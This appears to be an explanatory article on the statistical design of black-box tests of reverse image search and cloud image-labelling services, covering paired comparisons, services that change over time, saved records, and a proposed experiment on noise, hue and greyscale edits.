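Repeating a search with the same picture adds less information than searching with a new one. For *A Black Box Comparison of Machine Learning Reverse Image Search* (2023), Wekesa, DeCusatis and Zhu searched with 24 pictures, five times each. Google identified what the picture showed in 78 of 120 attempts, or 65%, compared with 50% for Yandex. If the 120 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Google would be 56 to 73%. But an engine that recognises a palace once will probably recognise it again. If all five attempts always agreed, there would be only 24 observations, and the interval would widen to about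 45 to 81%, making Google's lead much less certain.

### Comparing the same pictures before and after an edit

Two totals may not show what happened to individual pictures. Suppose two engines each find the true copy for 80 of 100 clean pictures and 70 of 100 edited ones.

| | Found clean, missed edited | Missed clean, found edited | Chance of so uneven a split without any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
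| Engine A | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Engine B | 20 | 10 | 9.9% |

The calculation leaves out pictures that had the same result both times. If the edit has no effect, each remaining picture is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. A split of 12 to 2 is rare in 14 tosses, while a split of 20 to 10 is fairly common in 30. The evidence against engine A is therefore stronger, although the totals are identical.

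In van Heerden's 2013 test, Google lost 39 pictures after the hue shift and gained none. By this method, the probability of that happening by chance is about four in a trillion. Google's search is unlikely to have become worse in general between the clean and the edited searches, because it lost none of the copies with higher contrast. The hue shift itself was almost certainly responsible.

### Services that change between tests

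For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected 1.76 million answers from commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they tested.

Three of the services, run by Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Everypixel, labelled images. The researchers sent each the same pictures in October 2020 and February 2022. Google's accuracy fell by 1% on one collection and rose by 3.7% on another. On COCO, a collection of 123,287 photographs, Everypixel's accuracy fell by more than 20%, and its answers stayed the same for fewer than 30% of the pictures. Anyone who had tested Everypixel with the unedited COCO pictures in 2020 and edited versions in 2022 could have blamed the edits for changes in over 70% of the answers, even if the edits had no effect.

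Leaving less time between tests makes it less likely that the service itself has changed, but does not rule it out. Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same pictures to labelling services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft about every eight days in 2018 and 2019. One of the three services, which they do not identify, changed its top label for 16% of 1,650 personal photographs and 6% of 5,000 pictures from the COCO dataset. The companies did not make such changes visible to customers.

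Some changes in a service over time could be mistaken for sensitivity to an edit. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) describes labels that shift from the subject of a picture to another aspect, such as its colour. If, between two tests, a service started labelling a greyscale picture of a cat "black and white" rather than "cat", the second test would seem to show that converting pictures to greyscale had become more harmful to labelling.

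Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, where Google now logs changes to the service, list a new label model on 21 June 2017, 75 days after the Washington team's noise test and before the cat test of 2019. Another became the default in December 2020. In August 2024, Google announced a third, which was to become the default after 90 days. The service also stopped returning "man" and "woman" as labels in February 2020. A test that counted any changed label as a failure would have counted this change too.

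During such a changeover, customers can call both the old and the new model by name. A tester could send the same noisy pictures to both and measure directly whether the new one handles them better. No one appears to have published a record of labelling services as broad as Chen and colleagues' that covers the years since 2022.

### Records that others can check

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat a test on it, but others can still check the count if the tester saved the answers. An archive needs the exact files uploaded, every complete reply, the time, the place, the browser and any model name. With these, a reader can apply a stricter criterion or look for a true copy that the tester overlooked. Cummaudo and colleagues published their data for such purposes, as did Chen and colleagues.

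A screenshot omits the uploaded file, the results further down the page and usually the searches that went as expected. Hannák and colleagues rejected screenshots from volunteers partly because volunteers would have covered fewer searches and no control search could have run at the same moment. A tester could forge an archive as well as a screenshot, but depositing the archive with a library or public repository at least establishes its date.

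Automated searches bring their own errors. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, report that Yandex limited the number of text searches from one internet address, then showed CAPTCHAs. Search engines also changed their page layouts without notice. In either case, a poorly written program finds no results on the page and records a failed search. Terms of use may forbid automated searches, so a tester should read them first and keep a dated copy.

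Earlier searches can also affect later ones. For *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), a researcher searched for train tickets to Manchester and then for "best pizza places". A Manchester result appeared among the pizza places, even in a private browsing window, and was gone after ten minutes. It is unclear whether picture searches affect one another in this way, but waiting between searches rules out the effect.

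Test pictures can spoil later tests by entering a search engine's index. Wekesa and colleagues expected engines to do better on pictures from an earlier published test than on photographs that nobody had uploaded, but found the opposite. The two sets showed different places and people, so this doesn't prove that publication is harmless. For a labelling test, unpublished photographs are the safest choice. In a test of copy search, the original must be in the index, but the tester has to keep the edited versions out of it. Otherwise, a later search with an edited picture may find that same edited picture.

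### A test of noise, hue and greyscale on one engine

The following design tests whether three ordinary edits make Google miss copies that it would otherwise find. It combines the controls above and could be used on another engine with few changes.

The tester draws photographs at random from Wikimedia Commons, shrinks them to a width of 640 pixels, removes the metadata and gives them neutral file names. The tester then runs a first search and keeps 100 photographs for which Google lists a true copy. At the rate Jones and Oyen found in 2022, finding these 100 would take about 160 photographs. The tester then makes seven versions of each, all in the same file format.

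| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clean, for a second search | Measures how often the engine misses a copy without any edit |
| Greyscale | Removes colour |
| Hue turned by 180 degrees | Makes colours unnatural and changes light and dark areas |
| Hue turned by 180 degrees, then greyscale | Keeps the changed light and dark areas without the unnatural colours |
| Impulse noise at 5, 15 and 30% (three versions) | Shows how failures grow with strength |

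If a service fails equally often on the hue-shifted picture in colour and in greyscale, but converting the original to greyscale does little harm, the changed pattern of light and dark is the likely cause. If it fails only on the coloured hue-shifted version, the unnatural colours are the likely cause.

In each round, seven browsers search for the seven versions of a photograph within the same minute, one version per browser. Each browser has its own internet address in the same town, and the versions rotate among the browsers so that the noisy picture doesn't always come from the same address. With 11 minutes between rounds, 100 rounds take just over 18 hours. If a browser gets a CAPTCHA or an error page, the tester repeats the whole round later. If the service's terms forbid automated searches, people can do the searches by hand over a longer period.

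The tester publishes the criterion for failure before starting. A search fails if the first ten results in Google's list of pages with the same or a similar image include no true copy. Two people check the results against the original without knowing which version of the picture was used in the search.

Each of 35 viewers sees one version of each of the 100 photographs and describes the subject in their own words, so every version gets five viewers. A version counts as recognisable if at least four of them name the subject. The report gives the engine's failures for all versions and separately for the recognisable ones.

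The tester compares each of the six edited versions with the second clean search, picture by picture. Because any of the six comparisons could give a false alarm, the significance threshold for each is 5%/6 = 0.83% instead of 5%. If a service misses eight pictures in an edited version that it found in the clean search, and finds none that it had missed, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance is 2/2⁸ = 0.78%, just under the threshold. If the hue shift made Google miss 14 of the 100 pictures, close to the rate in 2013, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 9 to 22%.

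Afterwards, the tester stores the replies and the edited files in a closed archive that search engines cannot read, and publishes the program and the random numbers used to make the noise so that anyone can recreate the files. Six months later, the tester can repeat the test on the same files, starting with the clean ones.
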